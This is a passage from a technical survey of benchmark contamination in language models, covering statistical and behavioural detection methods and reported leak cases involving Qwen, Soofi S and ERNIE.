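The prompt change keeps differences in willingness to guess from affecting comparisons between models given the same prompt, but it makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. In Haas and colleagues' test, which used a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of questions correctly and declined 64.5%. An Anthropic model from February 2026 scores 47% on Epoch's list, presumably with the new instruction. If Claude Opus 4 had guessed on every question it declined and got a quarter of them right, it would have scored about 35%, so more than half of the apparent 28-point gain could have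 come from the prompt.

Abstention also distorts comparisons between benchmarks. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and only 4.2 on FACTS, or 38% as much. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of the FACTS questions and 5% of those in SimpleQA Verified. Among questions the models attempted, accuracy rose by 13.7 points on SimpleQA Verified and 10.7 on FACTS, or 78% as much. The 78% is probably too high, because models tend to decline the questions they are least likely to get right. If both models had answered the questions they declined and got a quarter of them right, the gain on FACTS would be about half the gain on SimpleQA Verified.

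#### Revised question sets

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience to version 1.1. It removed easy questions and the 600 published questions, added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the judge from a Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna.

A single model's scores on both versions are a poor basis for linking them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67% on the original and 68% on the revision (version 1.1), which would suggest that the revision is very slightly easier. But Artificial Analysis reports that most models have lower net scores on the revision and attributes this to the removal of easy questions. The company has scores for 86 models on the revision, and could publish a proper conversion with the original scores of even half of them. Until then, Claude Opus 5.5's 66% on the revision can't be compared with Claude Opus 4.1's 36% on the original.

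Version 1.1 also creates a new selection effect. It removes questions as too easy if current models answer them correctly, which lowers the scores of today's leading models. A model released next year will not have had its score lowered this way, so it may appear to have improved more than it has.

#### Search and reasoning settings

Search has the largest effect on scores. Models get near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools, so a table that mixed these with closed-book scores could show a gain of over 40 points for a model that had not changed.

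Reasoning settings are easier to overlook. GPT-5.1 scored 43.2% on FACTS Parametric, 12.5 points below its predecessor GPT-5, although it declined to answer slightly fewer questions. OpenAI is unlikely to have released a model with so much less factual knowledge, and it is more likely that GPT-5.1 spent less time reasoning in its default setting, which Cheng and colleagues' table doesn't specify. A gain between two models is hard to interpret unless both had similar reasoning budgets on both benchmarks.

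### ConStat

Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Müller and Martin Vechev turned the comparison of benchmarks into a statistical test in *ConStat* (2024). They define contamination by its effect, as a score that is too high to match the model's performance elsewhere, so their method needs no access to training data. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference models, and test them on both the suspect benchmark and a reference benchmark.
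2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts a model's score on the suspect benchmark from its score on the reference benchmark.
3. Use the curve to find the expected score of the model under examination, and subtract this from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models, to see whether chance could have produced the excess.

The curve equates the scores, and because it need not be straight, the auditor doesn't have to choose between points and log-odds in advance. What an excess means depends on the reference benchmark. If the reference is reworded copies of the same questions, an excess shows that the model depends on the original wording. If it is new questions of the same kind, an excess can reveal memorised items, and if it is a different benchmark for the same ability, an excess can also reveal preparation for one benchmark's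 particular style. Rewording is the least useful of these for factual questions, because a model that has memorised an answer can often still give it when the question is reworded.

Dekoninck and colleagues found large excesses in several popular models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. Their tests covered mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge and were mostly multiple-choice, so their figures don't transfer to SimpleQA.

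The method can be applied on a small scale to Gemini 3 Pro, because eight earlier models have scores on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric. They average 34.8% on SimpleQA Verified and 39.3% on FACTS Parametric, with standard deviations of 16.8 and 19.4 points. Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% on FACTS Parametric is 1.91 standard deviations above average, so linear equating predicts a score of about 67% on SimpleQA Verified. A straight line fitted to the eight models' log-odds predicts 68%. The actual score was 72.1%, 4 or 5 points above the predictions.

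With only eight reference models, this excess could easily be chance. The 95% prediction interval from the log-odds line runs from about 50% to 83%. It is this wide partly because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on FACTS than any of the eight, so the line extends beyond the data. Some of the eight also declined many questions, which adds scatter. GPT-4.1 scored about 5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than the line predicts, as one would expect if it shares mistakes with GPT-4o.

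All eight reference models also came out after OpenAI published SimpleQA. If exposure raised their scores as much as Gemini 3 Pro's, the line would include the inflation and the excess would be zero. A proper test would need dozens of models, including many released before October 2024.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, and is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of each item:

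score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but other models that share benchmarks with each can link them.

Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150. On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146.2, Gemini 3 Pro 153.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1 and Claude Fable 5 162.5. The uncertainty is considerable. For example, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 143.4 to 152.0.

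In principle, an auditor could use the index as ConStat uses a reference benchmark, to look for models that score higher on SimpleQA Verified than their general capability predicts. Epoch includes SimpleQA Verified in the index, so the auditor would first have to recalculate it without that benchmark. Otherwise, an inflated score would also raise the prediction it is compared with.

A more serious obstacle is that factual knowledge doesn't follow general capability closely. Epoch gives Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Anthropic model from February 2026 the same index score, 156, but the first answers 74% of SimpleQA Verified correctly and the second 47%. Jackson and colleagues found that several models with good general scores did badly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well on its main score, and that models with more parameters tend to answer more factual questions correctly.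 An auditor who relied on the general index would therefore suspect many large models of contamination merely because of their broad factual knowledge.

A scale built only from closed-book tests of facts would avoid this, but it would need several benchmarks run on the same models with the same prompt. In the table above, only GPT-5 and the two earliest Gemini models have a usable score on all three benchmarks.

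## Detecting exposure in training text and model behaviour

A model that does better on SimpleQA Verified than its other scores predict may have been exposed to the questions, or the benchmark may suit it. Auditors can look for exposure directly by searching the training text for the questions, if they have it. Otherwise, they can measure how much probability the model assigns to the benchmark's wording, or hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in.

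### Searching the training text

Developers usually search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024). Runs this long don't suit short factual questions. SimpleQA's question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award has nine words, or eleven with its answer, so a strict 13-word rule could never flag it. A seven-word rule would, but it could also flag an ordinary biography of Michio Sugeno that mentions "the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010".

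*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and that Meta found contamination in over 16% of MMLU for Llama 2. But n-gram searches produce many false positives on reading tests such as SQuAD, according to *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023). SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a search will find them even if the training text contains none of the questions. For MMLU, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates pages that contain a question with its answer from pages that contain only the question.

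Some training text that matches a benchmark is older than the benchmark. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched two public collections of training text, C4 and the Pile, for items from seven benchmarks. TruthfulQA had the closest matches in meaning. Both collections date from 2020 or earlier and TruthfulQA came out in 2021, so the matching pages can't be copies of it. They are more likely to be its sources or other pages about the same misconceptions.

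Sainz and colleagues collected 566 reports on which benchmarks had turned up in which models or training collections. They list GPT-3 and Google's GLaM and FLAN models for both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Google's PaLM for TriviaQA. For TruthfulQA, they list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. But they count any result above 0% as contamination. The Llama 2 entry, for example, apparently comes from a test by Deng and colleagues in which the model guessed 2% of hidden answer options.

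Once developers have marked the items that match the training text, they can compare the model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for *BenchMarker* as outside researchers, searching Google instead of the training text for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They had GPT-5 judge whether a result contained the item itself or only the fact it tests. The search found 47% of the TruthfulQA items and 45% of the MMLU items. Ten models averaged 76% on the TruthfulQA items it found and 78% on the others. On MMLU, they averaged 85% on the items found and 75% on the others.

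Neither comparison shows how much exposure helped. All of TruthfulQA is on GitHub, so the items the search missed were exposed too, and models should score similarly on both groups. MMLU's ten-point difference could come from memorised answers, or the exam questions that students copy onto flashcard and tutoring sites may cover more familiar material.

### Test questions that recur in training sets

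Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions each have a training set, which developers may use freely, and a separate test set. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured how much the two sets overlap. The datasets' makers had split the questions at random and left no exact duplicates. But when annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with similar training questions, 28% to 34% were rewordings of training questions. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, one training question asks who "does" Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and the test question asks who "plays" it.

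The table gives percentage scores on Natural Questions. T5-11B and BART are closed-book models. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. Fusion-in-Decoder reads Wikipedia passages before answering.

| | All questions | Question recurs | Only the answer recurs | Neither recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
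| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART did no better than a program that can only look up answers in the question-and-answer pairs BART was trained on. About 25 of T5-11B's 36.6 points came from the one-third of test questions that repeated training questions.

Memorisation doesn't explain all of this. Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look the facts up, still scored 37 points higher on recurring questions than on those where neither question nor answer recurred. It had trained on the same questions, so part of its gap may be memory. But Lewis and colleagues also expect recurring answers to be common ones, such as countries and public figures, and questions about these are probably easier.

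The study is from 2020, and current models store far more facts than BART did. But a developer who trains a model on the public training set of Natural Questions still gives it near-copies of about a third of the test questions. Makers of private splits should also check for near-duplicates between the public and private halves. The questions in FACTS Parametric reflect what people look up, and many people look up the same things. If its two halves contain near-duplicates, publishing the public half has exposed part of the private one.

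### Unusually high probabilities

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the words of the text, each given the words before it. A variant called Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable words, because a text outside the training data usually contains a few very improbable ones.

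Results for a single text are often too noisy to be useful, as Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) explain in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. A model assigns high probabilities to plain sentences whether or not it was trained on them. A simple measure based on these probabilities was barely better than chance at detecting PopQA questions that had been planted once in the Hubble models' training data.

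#### The item-order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to combine weak signals from a whole benchmark. If the items in a file are in random order, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour that order over any other. A model that has trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The test has five steps:

1. Cut the file into r blocks of consecutive items, for example 50.
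2. Compute the log-probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times, and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the result of step 2. The difference for block i is sᵢ.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

The test statistic is

t = s̄ / (σ / √r)

where s̄ is the average of the differences and σ their standard deviation. Unlike most detectors, this one has a known rate of false alarms, provided that the published order really is random.

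Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with benchmarks deliberately mixed in, to find out how many copies of a benchmark the test needs. Ten copies of TruthfulQA gave a p-value below one in a trillion, and ten copies of Natural Questions gave an even smaller one. None of the three benchmarks included only once gave a significant result. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

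They then tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. They found no sign that any model had been exposed to Natural Questions, the closest of the eight to SimpleQA, with p-values from 0.46 to 0.95. The only result that stood out was Mistral's on a set of school science questions, where the p-value of 0.001 is borderline given that they ran about 30 tests. Oren and colleagues conclude that these models are unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times.

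*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several of them in versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, at a significance level of 0.001. Some of these results may be false positives. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model could assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one without having seen the file. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of MMLU's subject files because they suspected that the order wasn't random.

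For SimpleQA, the test would detect a model that had learned the answer key as one long file, but it would miss questions that appeared in training one at a time, in blog posts or as separate examples. It also requires the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which the companies behind leading closed models mostly don't provide.

### Asking the model to fill in what is missing

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can give it the opening of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. A match is stronger evidence of exposure when more of the question is missing. A model given "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in" only has to supply a year, which it could quite possibly guess. A perfect completion would be much harder to explain without exposure if the model were given only "Who received the". Even a long completion isn't conclusive, because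 models may complete a text verbatim without having explicitly trained on it, according to work by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues cited in *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026).

Deng and colleagues instead hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and told the model to fill the gap. A knowledgeable model can work out the right option, but there are many possible wrong ones. In a second test, they hid an important word of the question. The table shows how often models reproduced the missing text exactly.

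| | TruthfulQA, hidden word | TruthfulQA, hidden wrong option | MMLU, hidden wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 10% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 16% | 12% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 2% | 0% |

The MMLU results for OpenAI's models are hard to explain without exposure, particularly since Deng and colleagues had removed questions whose options resembled one another. The TruthfulQA results are weaker evidence, because a missing word can sometimes be guessed. Anyone who saw "Where did [blank] cookies originate?" might guess "fortune". When the researchers added the address of the web page behind each question, GPT-4's success rate rose to 29% and that of Anthropic's Claude Instant rose from 22% to 42%, but the address of a page about fortune cookies would largely reveal the missing word.

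Near-matches are even less reliable on TruthfulQA, because Deng and colleagues did not apply their filter for similar options there, so a model can partly match a hidden option by rewording a visible one. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) treats a score above 0.4 on a common measure of word overlap as a sign of contamination, and flags Google's Gemma 7B on TruthfulQA. The same threshold would also flag GPT-4, ChatGPT and Mistral 7B in the earlier study.

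As a check, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, and its success rate at guessing hidden options rose to almost 100%. So the method can detect heavy exposure. Measuring how often it gives false alarms requires questions that no model can have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test, using newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. Three models guessed far fewer hidden options there than on existing benchmarks, but still got a few right. Some of that difference may arise because the existing benchmarks had more predictable options.

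SimpleQA has no answer options to hide, but an auditor could use its errors to test for exposure. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the 4,326 items, or about 130, were faulty. If a model repeats many wrong reference answers where most of the web has the right one, it has probably seen the answer key. The auditor would first have to exclude errors that came from the source page, since a model could have learned those there.

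### The 2026 audit of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) report the widest range of figures in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, which examined 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, while tests of six models' behaviour flagged an average of 72.5%. These rates don't apply to SimpleQA, but the reasons they differ from each other matter for any benchmark.

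The web search probably missed some exposed questions. Reddy M and Karmakar used the search service Tavily to look up the first 150 characters of each question, and read only the short extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in those extracts along with the exact correct answer. Balepur and colleagues compared Tavily with human searchers on a different sample of questions. Their accuracy figures imply that Tavily, with GPT-5 as the judge, found only about a quarter of the items that people had found online. Reddy M and Karmakar call their 13.8% figure a lower bound.

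The behavioural figure is probably too high. A question counts towards it if the model produces at least half the words of a hidden wrong option, or exactly the right missing word in the question. The model reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options word for word. It could also infer some options from the others. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios offer four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", and anyone who sees three of them can work out the fourth. Deng and colleagues filtered out simple options of this kind, but Reddy M and Karmakar don't mention doing so.

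The audit compares the missing-word results with a baseline of 0.002%, the chance of picking the right word at random from a large vocabulary. But language models are trained to predict words from context, so they will often guess the missing word in a question they have never seen. A fair baseline would be the same model's success rate on new questions of the same kind, which the audit does not include.

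The two behavioural tests also flag the same questions barely more often than chance would predict. Excluding DeepSeek-R1, both tests flagged the same question about 25% of the time, according to the published rates, compared with the 23% expected if the tests were independent. Questions a model had memorised should trigger both tests, so the overlap should have been much larger.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of near-matches for hidden options, 76.6%, but no exact matches in either test. It also answered only 29.2% of a separate sample of four-option questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as "distributed memorization", meaning that the model has stored the gist of MMLU but not the wording. A fault in the marking seems more likely. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the marking program treated that reasoning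 as part of the reply, it would find many of the right words but never an exact match, and it could easily pick up the wrong answer letter.

#### Reworded questions

GPT-4o rewrote each of the 100 questions in that separate sample twice, once as a paraphrase and once with indirect references to people or things. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B lost almost 15 points on the indirect versions, but GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

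One would expect a drop from models that had memorised the wording, but indirect references also make a question harder, because answering it first requires working out who "Yoko Ono's spouse" is. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, and Reddy M and Karmakar report no check that each new version kept the same answer. Their figures are also inconsistent. The average drop from original to indirect wording is 11.5 points in the results by subject and 7.0 points in the results by model, although both should cover the same answers. Repeating the test on questions written after the models' training would show how much accuracy falls without any exposure.

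### How often the detectors are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested three statistical detectors on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the models had been trained on. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 checks (60%).

The strongest of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, combines several membership measures. It compares the suspect items with a reference set the model has not seen, and reports exposure if the suspect items score as significantly more familiar to the model. On Pythia models, where the training and held-out text came from the same sources, it was right in 28 of 32 checks.

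The detector did much worse on OLMo 2, whose developers document its training data. The developers trained it on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The detector correctly flagged GSM8K's training questions, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP in all three sizes of the model. It was right in 12 of 18 checks, while always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15. A few of these false alarms could be correct if OLMo 2's web text contained copies of the questions.

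The errors probably arose because the researchers used each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, which works only if the training and test questions are alike. If the training questions are shorter and plainer, a model trained on neither set will still assign them higher probabilities, and the detector will wrongly classify the difference in style as exposure. The difference is probably large in MMLU, since its only sizeable training split consists of questions taken from other tests.

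The other two detectors don't need a separate reference set, but both have problems. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a small language model write artificial reference text. When that model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its text differed so much from the real text that the differences hid any sign of exposure. CoDeC checks whether an item becomes more predictable to the tested model when another item from the same benchmark precedes it. If it doesn't, the tested model may already have learned what the benchmark looks like. On the Pythia models, CoDeC flagged every set of documents, including those the models hadn't trained on.

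Random public and private halves of a benchmark would suit LLM Dataset Inference much better than existing training and test splits. Kaggle could try this on FACTS Parametric with downloadable models, though each half has 1,052 questions, slightly fewer than Zarzecki and colleagues used. Researchers have mostly validated detectors on benchmarks older than those used to rate current models, as *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) points out.

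### From exposure to inflation

Even a perfect detector would show only what share of the items leaked, not how much each leaked item inflated the score. The gain could be large, or close to zero if the model has forgotten the items or would have answered them correctly anyway.

Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the gain from contamination at 5.4 points for MMLU's science and mathematics questions. They calculated this figure by multiplying the accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions flagged (0.181) and a fixed factor of 0.4, without measuring the gain directly. The result would have been the same if the flagged questions had been the ones the models answered least accurately. *LeakScale* (2026) treats the causal effect of exposure as a separate quantity to estimate.

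Flagged items may have been easier than unflagged ones from the start, so comparing scores on the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of exposure. This is likely with factual questions, because well-known facts appear on more web pages and questions about them are copied more often. An auditor would again need an older model's results on both groups.

A model that has learned a fact from its source article, rather than from the benchmark, will also assign a high probability to the right answer. A detector based on the probability of "Michio Sugeno" would therefore report exposure whenever the model knows the fact. Detectors for factuality benchmarks have to use information that the source article doesn't contain, such as the wording of the question, the order of the items or the mistakes in the answer key.

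### When no trace turns up

If the item-order test finds nothing, the model probably hasn't trained on many copies of the whole file. But the test becomes reliable only at about four copies, and in experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies raised scores by 5 to 20 points, depending on model size.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that paraphrased items, which can raise scores almost as much as the originals, are harder to detect with both Min-K% Prob and n-gram searches. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard late stage of training, erases the probability patterns that many detectors rely on.

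A low score on a test based on a model's replies may mean only that the model misunderstood the task. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other downloadable models they tried gave the correct answer to the question when told to supply the missing wrong option. A commercial model might also decline to reproduce text it has memorised.

Even a complete search of the training data would miss some forms of exposure. If a developer used SimpleQA only to choose between versions of a model or to select Wikipedia articles for training, the data would not contain the benchmark's questions in any wording.

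## Reported cases in released models

Outsiders have alleged that several released models owe part of their scores to exposed questions. The allegations about SimpleQA are among the least certain. The best-documented leaks involve tests of science, programming and school mathematics.

### Qwen models on SimpleQA

Epoch AI says in a notice on its SimpleQA Verified page that it suspects Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated. The notice includes no estimate of how many points exposure may have added, and Alibaba doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Alibaba hasn't released the model's weights, so outsiders can't run contamination detectors that need them.

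More figures are available for a smaller model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, which anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen team released it in July 2025 to replace an April version with the same number of parameters. The table shows the team's own results for both versions on knowledge tests, with each gain also given in log-odds. All but the first two tests are multiple-choice.

| | April version | July version | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
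|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.2% | 54.3% | 42.1 | 2.15 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 60.8% | 84.3% | 23.5 | 1.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 62.9% | 77.5% | 14.6 | 0.71 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 48.2% | 62.6% | 14.4 | 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 75.2% | 83.0% | 7.8 | 0.48 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 75.6% | 79.5% | 3.9 | 0.22 |

The SimpleQA gain is the largest on either scale. It put the July version well ahead of the other models in Qwen's comparison, which scored between 22.8% (Claude Opus 4) and 40.3% (GPT-4o). The July version also scored slightly higher than GPT-5, which got about 50 when Haas and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA, even though GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the Qwen model doesn't.

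Qwen says the new version made "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage across multiple languages", meaning it covers more little-known facts. The higher score on Chinese SimpleQA fits this explanation, but that benchmark is also public, so it can't serve as an audit test.

Differences in testing probably don't explain the jump. Qwen's figure for GPT-4o is close to the 38.2% that OpenAI reported for an earlier version, so there is no sign of unusually lenient marking. More guessing could have raised the score, but not by this much. Even if the April version declined every question it didn't get right, guessing at all of them and getting a quarter right would have raised its score to only 34%, 20 points below the July version's.

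A search tool can also produce a surprising SimpleQA score. In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, Hugging Face user phil111 complained about a developer who had posted a score obtained with retrieval. Models that use retrieval usually score far above 54%, though, and Qwen listed its result beside ordinary closed-book scores.

The timing isn't clear evidence of a leak either. OpenAI published the answer key six months before the April version came out, so both versions could have been trained on it. If leaked questions caused the jump, the July version must have been trained on more copies of them, been trained on them later in the process, or retained them better.

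Alibaba could also have trained the July version intensively on the kinds of articles that SimpleQA draws on. Lin, Berges and colleagues used this method without using any of the Wikipedia-based questions, and got an even larger gain on them.

#### Independent checks

The day after the model's release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507* that he hadn't seen any independent benchmark results. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, measured the model's score on them at 11%, while Qwen had reported 41.8%. ARC-AGI doesn't directly test factual knowledge, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on Qwen's SimpleQA figure until someone else has reproduced it.

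Reproducing the figure would only show that Qwen had reported it correctly, because a model that has memorised the questions will do equally well whoever tests it. Epoch AI has compared the GPQA scores that developers report with its own reruns and found that they generally match.

In *An Improvement, But Q3 30b Still Has Very Little General Knowledge*, phil111 reported that a smaller model from the same July series, with 30 billion parameters, scored 57.1 out of 100 on his own informal test of broad knowledge, up from 42.3. This suggests that some of the improvement was real, but the model still did worse than Llama 3.2 3B, which has a tenth of the parameters. He judged that its knowledge matched a SimpleQA score of about 3 and that any notably higher score would have to come from contamination. However, this is one person's test of a different model, and he gives only one example, a question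 about the cast of a television comedy.

According to The Decoder, researchers who tested the Qwen2.5 series on newly generated maths problems concluded that it relied heavily on memorised data, but left open whether this applied to Qwen3. This makes a leak in the newer models more plausible, but it isn't evidence about SimpleQA.

Qwen reported an exceptional rise in one model's score, and an experienced evaluator distrusts the result of another Qwen model, but nobody has shown that leaked questions raised either score.

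Anyone with enough computing power could test the April and July versions on the public half of FACTS Parametric. Google published those 1,052 questions in December 2025, five months after the July version came out, so they are new to both versions. If the July version also does far better than the April version on them, most of its SimpleQA gain is probably real, provided that neither version was among the five models used to filter FACTS. The item-order test is another option.

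### Soofi and the mislabelled test set

In July 2026, a German consortium confirmed that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of its model, Soofi S. The model has 30 billion parameters, handles German and English, and was funded by Germany's economics ministry. The consortium published the training data in unusual detail, including a dataset called QA-base, which was meant to contain reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Shortly after the release, people noticed that QA-base also contained reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark on which the consortium had reported scores.

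In a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm the finding and explain the mistake. Benchmark makers usually publish practice questions under the label "train" and test questions under "test". GPQA has no practice questions, and on Hugging Face its entire test set carries the default label "train". The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it took the test set, reworded it and translated it into German.

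QA-base made up about 0.05% of the text prepared for annealing, the last major stage of training, when developers concentrate on their best data. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 correct answers.

The consortium didn't train a comparison model without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how many of the 22 points came from the leak. The whole GPQA gain could be real, since scores also rose over the same period by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and by 18.3 on HumanEval, a programming test. It could also be mostly inflation, since planted paraphrases have raised scores by more than 11 points in experiments. The consortium plans to release intermediate versions of the model, so someone could repeat part of the annealing from one of these, once with the original QA-base and once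 with the corrected one, and compare the results.

The consortium had tracked the GPQA score throughout training but noticed nothing unusual, because the score rose gradually and by a normal amount. Droste and colleagues conclude that developers can't distinguish this kind of inflation from real improvement by tracking a score during training.

When the consortium checked the rest of QA-base, it found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Soofi S is therefore a released model with confirmed contamination from a factuality benchmark. No published score depends on the leak, because the consortium never tested Soofi S on TruthfulQA. It disclosed the leak so that nobody else would mistake a high TruthfulQA score for real ability.

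The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores in both languages and recalculated the average of every model in its comparison without them. It also released a corrected dataset, but it doesn't report retraining the model. In future, it will check each benchmark's practice questions against the original publication, which addresses the cause of the leak, and search the final training text for word sequences that also appear in its tests. The search alone would probably have missed most of this leak, since the questions had been reworded and half of the material was in German.

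### Test questions that a model writes out unprompted

Baidu released the weights of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on 6 November 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model*, 2026). It is a base model, which has had pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Later that month, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported much stronger evidence of exposure for this model than exists for the Qwen models.

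Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a test question, and stop it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues let the models keep generating text. A base model will then normally invent more questions in the same style, but ERNIE often wrote out the next questions in the test set, in their original order and with the correct answers, although none had appeared in the prompt. On HumanEval, it reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the original problems.

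The team counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of items that leaked in five of the benchmarks.

| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
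| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

It is very hard to see how ERNIE could have done this without training on the test files. The method can give false alarms when questions are closely related. On WinoGrande, whose sentences come in nearly identical pairs, 13% to 14% of the items appeared to have leaked for each of the four models, probably because a model shown one sentence can produce the other. That explanation doesn't apply to a programming problem with a misspelling in it. The results don't show whether Baidu included the tests deliberately or collected copies from the web by accident, and the company doesn't seem to have responded.

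The bottom row, TriviaQA, is the most relevant to factuality. It is the only one of the 20 benchmarks that asks for short factual answers without offering options or a passage to read, and hardly any of it leaked, even from ERNIE. Heavy exposure to some benchmarks therefore doesn't imply exposure to all of them. But the team didn't test SimpleQA or TruthfulQA, and their method could miss questions that a model had learned individually or in different wording.

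Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

These drops overstate the inflation, and the corrected scores are best read as a worst case, because a model would have answered some leaked questions correctly anyway. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score, for example, fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. If ERNIE would have answered 80% of the leaked questions correctly without the leak, its score would have been about 82%, and the inflation would be 16 points instead of 84.

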